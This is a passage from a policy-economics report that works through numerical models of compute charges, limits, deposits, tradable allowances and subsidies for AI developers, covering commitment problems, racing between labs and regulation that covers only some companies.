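Jiang and colleagues propose a deposit instead. In their simplest game, a leading firm can raise its profit by an eighth if it promises a certain output and then produces a quarter less. A third party therefore takes a deposit from the firm and reduces the firm's payoff if it breaks its promise. In the two-year example, the regulator gains 2.5 by reconsidering, so a deposit slightly above 2.5 would make its promise of 4 credible. Jiang and colleagues suggest an industry association, a government department or a bank as the third party. None of these could easily take money from a national government, so deposits seem better suited to an agreement between countries, if the countries could agree on who should hold them.

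The developer can gain when the regulator breaks a promise. In the two-year example, the developer keeps 48.5 if the regulator reconsiders and 36 if the regulator keeps its word, because reconsidering lowers the charge. Vallée (2018) finds something similar in *Comparison of different Stackelberg solutions in a deterministic dynamic pollution control*, where a regulator taxes a polluting monopolist while pollution accumulates. In Vallée's simulations, both the regulator and the firm can gain when the regulator keeps revising its taxes, contrary to the usual assumption that this harms the firm. The firm may then accept the revisions willingly. Breaking a promise still makes the regulator's next one less believable.

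Vallée also considers a regulator that commits to a rule rather than a series of tax rates. The regulator announces an output target for the firm and a tax rate that changes if the firm misses the target. If the rule gets the regulator exactly what it wants, the regulator has no reason to abandon it. The announced target influences the firm, as the limit did under a quadratic charge.

### Why a charge on yearly compute escapes the problem

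When the regulator charges for each year's compute instead of accumulated capability, the developer in the linear model uses 13 − t units, where t is the current year's rate. Next year's rate will change how much compute the developer uses next year, but it doesn't affect this year's choice, because a unit of capability built today earns 0.6 a year regardless. Kydland and Prescott show that the problem disappears when later policy has no effect on earlier choices, as is the case here.

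The two-year example confirms this when a separate charge for each year's compute replaces the single charge at the end. Each yearly charge costs society 0.625t², half as much as the single charge did. The regulator chooses a rate of 4 in both years, and the net gain is 10, the same as with a promise that the regulator keeps, but without the need for a promise. If each yearly charge cost as much as the single one, the best rate would be 3 and the net gain would drop to −5. Yearly charges can therefore replace a believable promise only if they don't cost too much more to administer.

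Martín-Herrán and Rubio reach a related result in *On Coincidence of Feedback and Global Stackelberg Equilibria* for games with a single stock, in which the regulator taxes or subsidises each unit of the players' current activity. If such a tax can bring about the efficient outcome, committing to a tax rule at the start gives the same result as choosing the rate afresh at every moment, because the rule already gives the regulator what it wants at each date. This holds even when players care about the future, but it doesn't cover a regulator that finds charging costly, since that regulator deliberately stops short of the efficient outcome.

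In 1981, Bergstrom and colleagues showed that a series of subsidies could make a monopolist extract a natural resource at the best rate. Karp and Livernois later pointed out that this result assumed the regulator would stick to the series. They found subsidy rules based on the current stock of the resource that achieved the same rate without that assumption.

If capability makes later compute more productive, expectations about future enforcement still matter, although much less than under a charge on capability itself. With g = 0.03 as before, a developer that expects to use 4 units a year in future values a unit of capability at 3.6. If it expects the regulator to relent and let it use 8, the value rises to (0.6 + 0.03 × 8)/0.2 = 4.2, and it uses 0.6 more units today at the same rate.

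### Limits based on past use

Regulators often revise limits based on what companies have done, which can weaken a rate even when everyone believes it will be applied. Suppose the regulator sets equal penalty and subsidy rates of 6 and adds half of this year's compute to next year's limit. An extra unit of compute costs a company 6 this year but raises next year's limit by half a unit, which is worth 3 next year. At a discount factor of 0.9 (a payment next year is worth 90% of the same payment now), that is worth 2.7 today. The rate of 6 therefore has the same effect as a rate of 3.3, and compute in the one-period example rises from 4 units to 6.7.

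| How this year's compute changes later limits | Effective rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 6 | 4 |
| Adds half of it to next year's limit | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Adds a quarter of it to each of the next two years' limits | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Adds all of it to next year's limit | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| Subtracts half of it from next year's limit | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Spreading the increase over two years hardly helps. The last row shows that a regulator can also reverse the effect by requiring the developer to offset some of this year's use next year. Under that rule, a rate of about 4.1 is enough to hold the developer at 4 units.

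Suppose next year's limit is 2 plus half of this year's compute, so that a developer using 4 units keeps a limit of 4. Exceeding the limit slightly earns the developer 6 per extra unit this year. It also allows half as much extra compute next year, a quarter as much the year after, and so on. Together these gains are worth 10.9 per unit today, so a penalty of 6 no longer deters the developer. To hold compute at 4 under this rule, the regulator would have to charge 10.9 per unit, and a penalty-only scheme needs the same rate.

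Under such a rule, promising tougher penalties for next year leads the developer to use more compute this year. If the developer expects the rate to double to 12 next year, a higher limit next year becomes twice as valuable. The effective rate this year falls from 3.3 to 0.6, and compute rises to 9.4 units, nearly as much as the developer would use without regulation.

A limit can change over time without creating this incentive if it depends on what the regulator learns about the danger rather than on how much compute the developer has used. For a regulator unsure what else the companies know, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommends hard quotas that tighten or loosen as the regulator's beliefs change. *Technology Speed Limits* reaches a similar conclusion for technology that society can't reverse. Its adaptive speed limits work whatever the firm learns or prefers, and they are the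 only such rule that the regulator would not later want to abandon. In practice, much of the evidence about danger will come from the developers, who might hold back bad news if it would tighten their limits.

### When an early announcement brings compute forward

Regulators usually give companies notice of new rules. In the linear model, this notice doesn't lead a developer to rush its work through before a limit takes effect. If the regulator announces a limit of 4 units for next year, the developer still uses 13 this year, because the later limit doesn't change what a unit of compute is worth to it now. An announced charge on capability reduces the compute it uses now, as the five-year example showed. An announced limit on compute also reduces current use if capability makes later compute more productive, because the developer will have less compute to use that capability with.

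The rush occurs when compute this year can replace compute next year, for example because a developer can run the same experiments in either year. The one-period example can represent this if each unit used in one year lowers the marginal value of compute in the other year by 0.5. Without regulation, the developer uses about 6.7 units in each year. If the developer learns that next year's limit will be 4 units, with a penalty high enough to enforce it, the developer uses 8 units this year. This year's increase offsets half of next year's cut, so the total falls only from 13.3 to 12.

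The developer also rushes if its current use will determine its future limit. Suppose the regulator charges nothing this year but will apply equal rates of 6 from next year, with a limit equal to half of this year's compute. An extra unit now earns 2.7 next year, so the developer uses 12.7 units instead of 10. If the same base year sets the limit for five years, it uses about 21 units. A regulator can avoid this by choosing a base year that has already ended when it announces the scheme.

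A rush to release open weights before a fee starts would do permanent damage, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. If the regulator announces that a release fee of 20 will start next year, a developer that loses only 5 by publishing early will do so to avoid the fee. The regulator should therefore apply the fee from the day of the announcement.

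## Several developers in competition

The analysis so far has assumed that a developer plans alone, but real developers watch one another. Compute is often worth more to a company when a rival is using a lot of it, because the company would lose customers and investors if it fell behind. A charge on one developer therefore changes what its rivals do, and a rate that worked for a single developer may be too low when several compete.

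### Two developers that spur each other on

Add a second developer with the same benefit curve, and add 0.5x₁x₂ to each developer's payoff. Under equal rates of t, developer 1 receives

10x₁ − 0.5x₁² + 0.5x₁x₂ − t(x₁ − L₁)

Each unit the rival uses raises the marginal value of developer 1's compute by 0.5, so its best response is

x₁ = 10 − t + 0.5x₂

Developer 2 reasons in the same way. In a Nash equilibrium here, where each developer's choice is the best response to the other's, both use 2(10 − t) units. As before, their limits L₁ and L₂ change only lump sums.

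Without regulation, each developer uses 20 units, twice what it would use alone. If both started at 10, each would want 15, then 17.5, and so on towards 20. Because of the same feedback, the regulator's old rate of 6 limits each developer to 8 units instead of 4. When both use 4 units, the next unit is worth 10 − 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 to each, so the regulator has to charge 8 to hold them there.

Mistakes in setting the rate also have larger effects when developers compete. If the rate is too low by 1, each developer uses 2 extra units of compute, whereas a single developer would use 1. By Weitzman's reasoning, this makes fixing the amount of compute more attractive than setting a rate.

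With penalties alone and a limit of 4 units for each developer, a penalty of 8 per excess unit is again enough, provided that each expects the other to obey. A developer that expects its rival to keep using 20 units would value the first excess unit at about 16, so a penalty of 16 would make both obey from the start. If the penalty is 9, both start at 20 units, and each responds to what the other did last, they use 11 units each, then 6.5, then 4.25, and finally 4, so early violations don't prove that the penalty is too low.

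A fixed fine is less reliable. Breaking the limit is worth 32 to a developer if its rival obeys and 128 if its rival uses 20 units. Under a fine of 50, both developers may obey or both may use 20 units, and in either case neither would gain by changing its choice alone. To avoid the second outcome, the regulator can raise the fine above 128 or try to convince each developer that the other will obey.

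### Charging only one developer

Suppose the regulator can charge developer 1 but not developer 2, perhaps because developer 2 is abroad. At a rate of 6, developer 1 first cuts its compute from 20 units to 14. Developer 2 then needs less compute to keep up, so it cuts to 17, which leads developer 1 to cut further. Developer 1 settles at 12 units and developer 2 at 16.

| Rate for developer 1 | Rate for developer 2 | Compute of developer 1 | Compute of developer 2 | Total |
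|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 12 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The regulator can bring the total down to 16 either by charging both developers 6 or by charging one of them 12. The developers' combined benefit is 160 if both are charged but 128 if only one is, because charging one leaves it short of compute while the other uses units worth little to it. Charging only developer 1 also cannot bring the total below 10, since developer 2 would still use 10 units even if developer 1 stopped completely. If danger depends on the most advanced developer, a charge of 6 on one of them lowers the relevant figure only from 20 to 16.

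The uncovered developer cuts back too, but this depends on the sign of the extra term. If the developers compete for the same customers or the same scarce chips, one developer's compute may lower the value of the other's. With −0.5x₁x₂ in each payoff, each developer uses about 6.7 units without regulation. A charge of 3 on developer 1 lowers its compute to 2.7 units but raises its rival's to 8.7, which offsets half of the reduction.

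Developers may also move their compute to places where the charge doesn't apply. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey taxes on compute, robots and other capital as ways to share the gains from AI. They warn that capital is far more mobile than labour, so in many cases such taxes would need international cooperation. Without it, they expect tax havens and creative transfers within multinational companies.

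### Whether rivals would welcome a common limit

The extra term makes each developer better off when its rival uses more compute, which is a poor description of a race. As a result, each keeps 200 without regulation but only 40 when both use 4 units. Suppose each developer also loses 12 for every unit its rival uses. This loss changes none of the choices above, because neither developer can choose its rival's compute. But each now ends up with −40 without regulation and −8 when both use 4 units, before any payments. Both would prefer the limit, although neither would keep to it without enforcement.

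The loss of 12 per unit also cuts the subsidy needed to get each developer to join a voluntary scheme from about 68 to less than 4, because a developer that leaves prompts its rival to use more. At equal rates of 8, a developer that stays out uses about 14.7 units, and its rival inside the scheme increases its use from 4 units to 9.3. If the whole scheme lapsed when either developer left, both would join without any subsidy.

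### Tradable allowances

A regulator that doesn't trust its estimate of the right rate can issue a fixed number of allowances and let the developers trade them. In the example, 8 allowances produce a price of 8, and each developer uses 4 units.

| Total allowances | Given to developer 1 | Given to developer 2 | Price | Compute of each | Paid by developer 2 to developer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
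| 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

The total number of allowances determines how much compute the developers use. The division of the allowances affects only who pays whom, as the limit does in the equal-rate scheme. If a discovery raised the value of the first bit of compute from 10 to 12, a fixed rate of 8 would let each developer double its compute to 8 units. With 8 allowances, their combined compute would stay at 8 units and the price would rise to 10.

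A cap cancels out voluntary restraint. If one developer gives up a unit of compute, its rival buys the spare allowance and the total doesn't change. Under a fixed rate, the rival responds by using half a unit less.

The table assumes that neither developer tries to influence the price, which is doubtful with only two developers. If developer 1 holds all 8 allowances and can decide how many to sell, it does best by selling 3.2 at a price of 9.2 and using the other 4.8 itself. The initial division of allowances now affects how much compute each developer uses, but the total is still 8.

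Bornstein and Bedi would measure allowances in units of power, such as one megawatt, and let companies save unused ones for later years. A company that exceeded its allowances would face a harsh penalty. Each company's initial allocation would be its output, measured in operations, times a benchmark for power per operation, times an adjustment factor. The government could lower the factor for companies that broke the rules or abused a monopoly.

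This system would not fix the total, because the allocation grows with the number of operations. More efficient chips would also let a company perform more operations with the same allowances. Bornstein and Bedi distinguish cap-and-trade from credit programmes, in which companies earn credits for staying below a baseline and total pollution can still rise, but their own allocation rule has the same weakness. The system also exempts training, which would leave a large amount of computation uncapped. They estimate that OpenAI alone uses around 10²⁷ operations a year to answer users, and that training a leading model takes nearly as many.

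They also discuss objections about growth. One study they cite estimates that regulation in general reduced American economic growth by about 0.8% a year between 1980 and 2012. For AI specifically, they cite an estimate that complying with the EU AI Act costs companies up to $35,000 a year, not counting certification and other requirements. Large developers would hardly notice this cost, but it could discourage small ones. Giving small companies free allowances that they could sell would offset it.

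The security objection is that a country that restrains its own developers may lose to one that doesn't. Bornstein and Bedi quote the White House's position that the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". In the two-developer example, the developers have equal amounts without regulation, but when one is held to 4 units, its unregulated rival has 12.

They answer that scarcity encourages efficiency. American export controls limited Chinese developers' access to the best chips, and one of those developers, DeepSeek, reached roughly frontier performance at a fraction of the usual cost. This helps answer the objection about competitiveness, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to limit capability. If a shortage of compute leads developers to find better methods, a cap on compute restrains them less than the reduction in compute alone would suggest.

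A regulator can't simply extend the charge to a missing developer in another country. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, *Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes one alternative, in which the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. In the example, that threat would have to replace the missing rate of 8 on developer 2. The compute model can't be used to judge whether such a threat would be believable or safe.

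### Dearer compute, cheaper compute and safety

The two-developer example counts compute but not what the developers do with it. In the race that Jensen and colleagues model, a developer that spends Xₚ on performance and Xₛ on safety achieves

performance = B·Xₚ^β

safety = A·Xₛ^α / performance^θ

A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. Its safety is its odds of not causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means a one-in-five chance of disaster. In the main version of the model, every developer can cause a disaster. A disaster also destroys the winner's prize.

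The condition θ > α/β for a higher compute price to improve safety follows from what happens when a developer doubles both kinds of spending. Its safety changes by a factor of

2^(α − θβ)

If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, the factor is 0.71. Cheap compute then increases systems' power faster than their safety, and a higher price slows this down. If θ is 0.5, the factor is 1.19, so more compute improves safety and a higher price reduces it. A full answer must also account for changes in how developers divide their compute. Jensen and colleagues' numerical results do this, but they are not a proof.

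In the model, a regulator can also offer each developer a different price. If one developer's compute becomes cheap enough while its rival still pays the old price, the chance of a disaster falls towards zero. The rival can barely compete, so the favoured developer doesn't have to rush and can use its cheap compute for safety. But unless θ is low, safety gets worse as one developer's price begins to fall, and improves only once that developer's lead is large.

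This result depends on the prize having a fixed size. A developer that valued better performance for its own sake would have a reason to keep pushing for it even without a rival, and the chance of a disaster might not fall to zero. The subsidy would also give one company overwhelming control of the technology, which the model doesn't count as a danger. In the two-developer compute example, where nothing can make a rival give up, a subsidy of 6 for each unit that developer 1 uses raises compute to 28 and 24 units.

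A subsidy for unused compute has the opposite effect, because it makes using compute more expensive. Paying developer 1 a subsidy of 6 for each unused unit leads it to use 12 units and the other developer to use 16, the same result as charging developer 1 a penalty of 6 per unit used. In Jensen and colleagues' race, such a payment would also favour the other developer. A regulator that paid a careful company to reward its restraint might therefore help a careless one take the lead.

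Jensen and colleagues examine which developer to subsidise when the subsidy would halve that developer's compute price. If one developer gets more performance from the same compute, it is the better one to subsidise when θ is moderately high, but when θ is higher still, it is safest to subsidise neither. They also consider developers that disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is almost effortless, the subsidy should go to the other. If the disagreement is small, subsidising the more careful developer often makes a disaster more likely.

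If one developer is more careful because it expects greater losses from a disaster, however, subsidising the less careful developer is often safer. The subsidised developer feels less pressure to hurry, and its careful rival won't give up much safety to keep up. Unequal penalties also change relative prices, so raising the penalty only for the less careful developer won't necessarily make a disaster less likely.

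### When firms slow down without a regulator

Developers have their own reason to hold back if a disaster would end their profits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant fraction f of full speed, whatever the firms do. There is no risk unless a firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. While one is ahead, a disaster can occur at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens.

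In the model, development costs nothing. A firm's profit grows at rate u while its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a smaller rate w while its rival's does. (The letters f, u and w replace the paper's, which have other meanings in this report.) The paper studies racing, in which both firms always develop at full speed, and pacing. Under pacing, firms whose capabilities are level with each other and with safety advance only as fast as safety does, and a leader may wait for its rival to catch up.

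If the disaster rate is constant once capability is ahead of safety, the paper finds that:

- below (1 − f)(u − w), racing is stable and lasting joint pacing from a safe tie is not;
- between that value and (1 − f)u, both are stable;
- above (1 − f)u, pacing is stable and racing is not.

When two firms both race instead of pacing, their profit growth rises by (1 − f)(u − w), which is worthwhile only if it exceeds the disaster rate. The upper value is larger because it applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. If that firm slows down, it loses the profit from its own progress but is still harmed by its rival's progress.

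With u = 2, w = 1 and f = 0.5, the two values are 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.9, each firm's payoff is 0.40 from pacing and about 0.34 from racing. Both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. The fixed fine of 50 created the same kind of trap. If safety advances at 0.9 of full speed, the two values fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing is unstable at the same disaster rate of 0.9.

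Secrecy makes restraint harder. If rivals can see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, some time after building it, the firm can race unnoticed and gain a lead before anyone responds. When both outcomes are possible, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. With the numbers above, the paper's formula puts the maximum delay at about 0.61 time units for a disaster rate of 0.9, but only 0.09 for a rate of 0.6. According to the paper, outside evaluators who report on models before deployment would therefore be useful.

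This model has no regulator, but it shows which penalties could help. A tax that took the same share of profit at every level of capability would change nothing, because it would shrink the payoffs from racing and pacing by the same proportion. A charge that took a larger share as capability rose would lower u. Lowering u from 2 to 1.5 would reduce the two values to 0.25 and 0.75, and racing would no longer be stable at a disaster rate of 0.9. If racing and pacing were both possible outcomes, a regulator might not need a penalty, since announcing a pace could be enough to convince each firm that the other would keep to it.

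The firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also counted some of the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. But the model has just two firms, and they can't influence how fast safety improves.

### One lab's restraint and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan asks how much faster three labs develop than they would under a common rule. Each lab chooses a constant share of its compute to devote to capability research and spends 5% on safety. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys what all three stand to gain.

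A lab in this race bears a third of the hazard its own speed creates but gets the full benefit of finishing earlier. It accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the industry's cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, whereas 0.25 points would be enough under a rule common to all labs. Racing labs follow Gan's full-speed path, which takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff cuts capability research from 50% of compute to 0.06%, which extends development to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%.

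The contest for the prize accounts for much of this difference, but how much depends on which cause Gan removes first. If Gan first removes the contest, the risk falls from 75% to 12%. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard it creates, the risk falls from 75% to 33%. Either change alone slows the labs a great deal because the effects of the two causes multiply.

Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all three:

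| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share its rivals choose | Risk if only that lab holds back | Risk if all labs do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The rivals slow down somewhat, as the uncovered developer did in the compute example. In Gan's model, whether they slow down depends on the size of the prize. For a small change near an even race between three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, and speed up if the prize is smaller.

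Gan doesn't include a penalty, but the formulas show roughly how large one would have to be. Suppose all three labs are following the common rule. By finishing a month earlier, a lab would gain 2.5% of its expected payoff from better odds of winning and 0.25% from getting its money sooner, and lose about 0.08% from the hazard it bears. To deter this, a penalty would have to take at least 2.7% of the lab's expected payoff for each month it finished early. If the regulator covered only one lab, the same penalty could deter that lab, but most of the risk would remain.

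Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed or set penalties, so the labs in the model keep racing. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by moving 75% of their compute into capability research. The risk would still fall, but only to 54%.

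In the model, if labs published every capability finding immediately, they would slow down as much as they would under the common rule. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all the others, so each would have to take the full hazard into account. In practice, labs publish only some of their findings, and with a delay. Publishing would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

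The numbers rest on strong assumptions. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research, so the model doesn't independently predict that speed. Labs in the model also can't change course during the race. With an assumed risk of 25% at full speed, the common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8%, but less of the gap comes from the contest.

### Safety floors that cover only one company

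Partial coverage can do more harm when companies build on one another's work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a supply chain in which a generalist company creates an AI model and a specialist company adapts it, as in Qiu and colleagues' model of openness. In the simplest version, the revenue they share depends only on the safety of the final product. Each company pays for its own safety work, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company, and a company that doesn't meet its minimum must leave the market.

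Suppose the generalist and the specialist split revenue equally, a product with safety x earns x in total, and a safety improvement of y costs y². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5 and each earns about 0.19. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly below the unregulated level. The generalist can stop its own safety work, because the specialist will have to make up the difference. The final level falls to 0.49. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's drops to about 0.005, which is still just enough to keep it in business.

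Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these cost curves, some weak floor on the specialist reduces safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. A floor at or above the unregulated level can't reduce safety. Both companies can benefit if both face floors. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each earns 0.25. Each company already wanted the other to do more, but neither could rely on a promise.

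For compute penalties, the closest parallel is a rule that covers companies that fine-tune models but not those that train them. Such a rule could shift work and costs between the two without improving the final product. However, Laufer and colleagues do not study rival developers or compute limits. Every company in their model either meets its floor or leaves, so they do not show how large a penalty enforcement would require.
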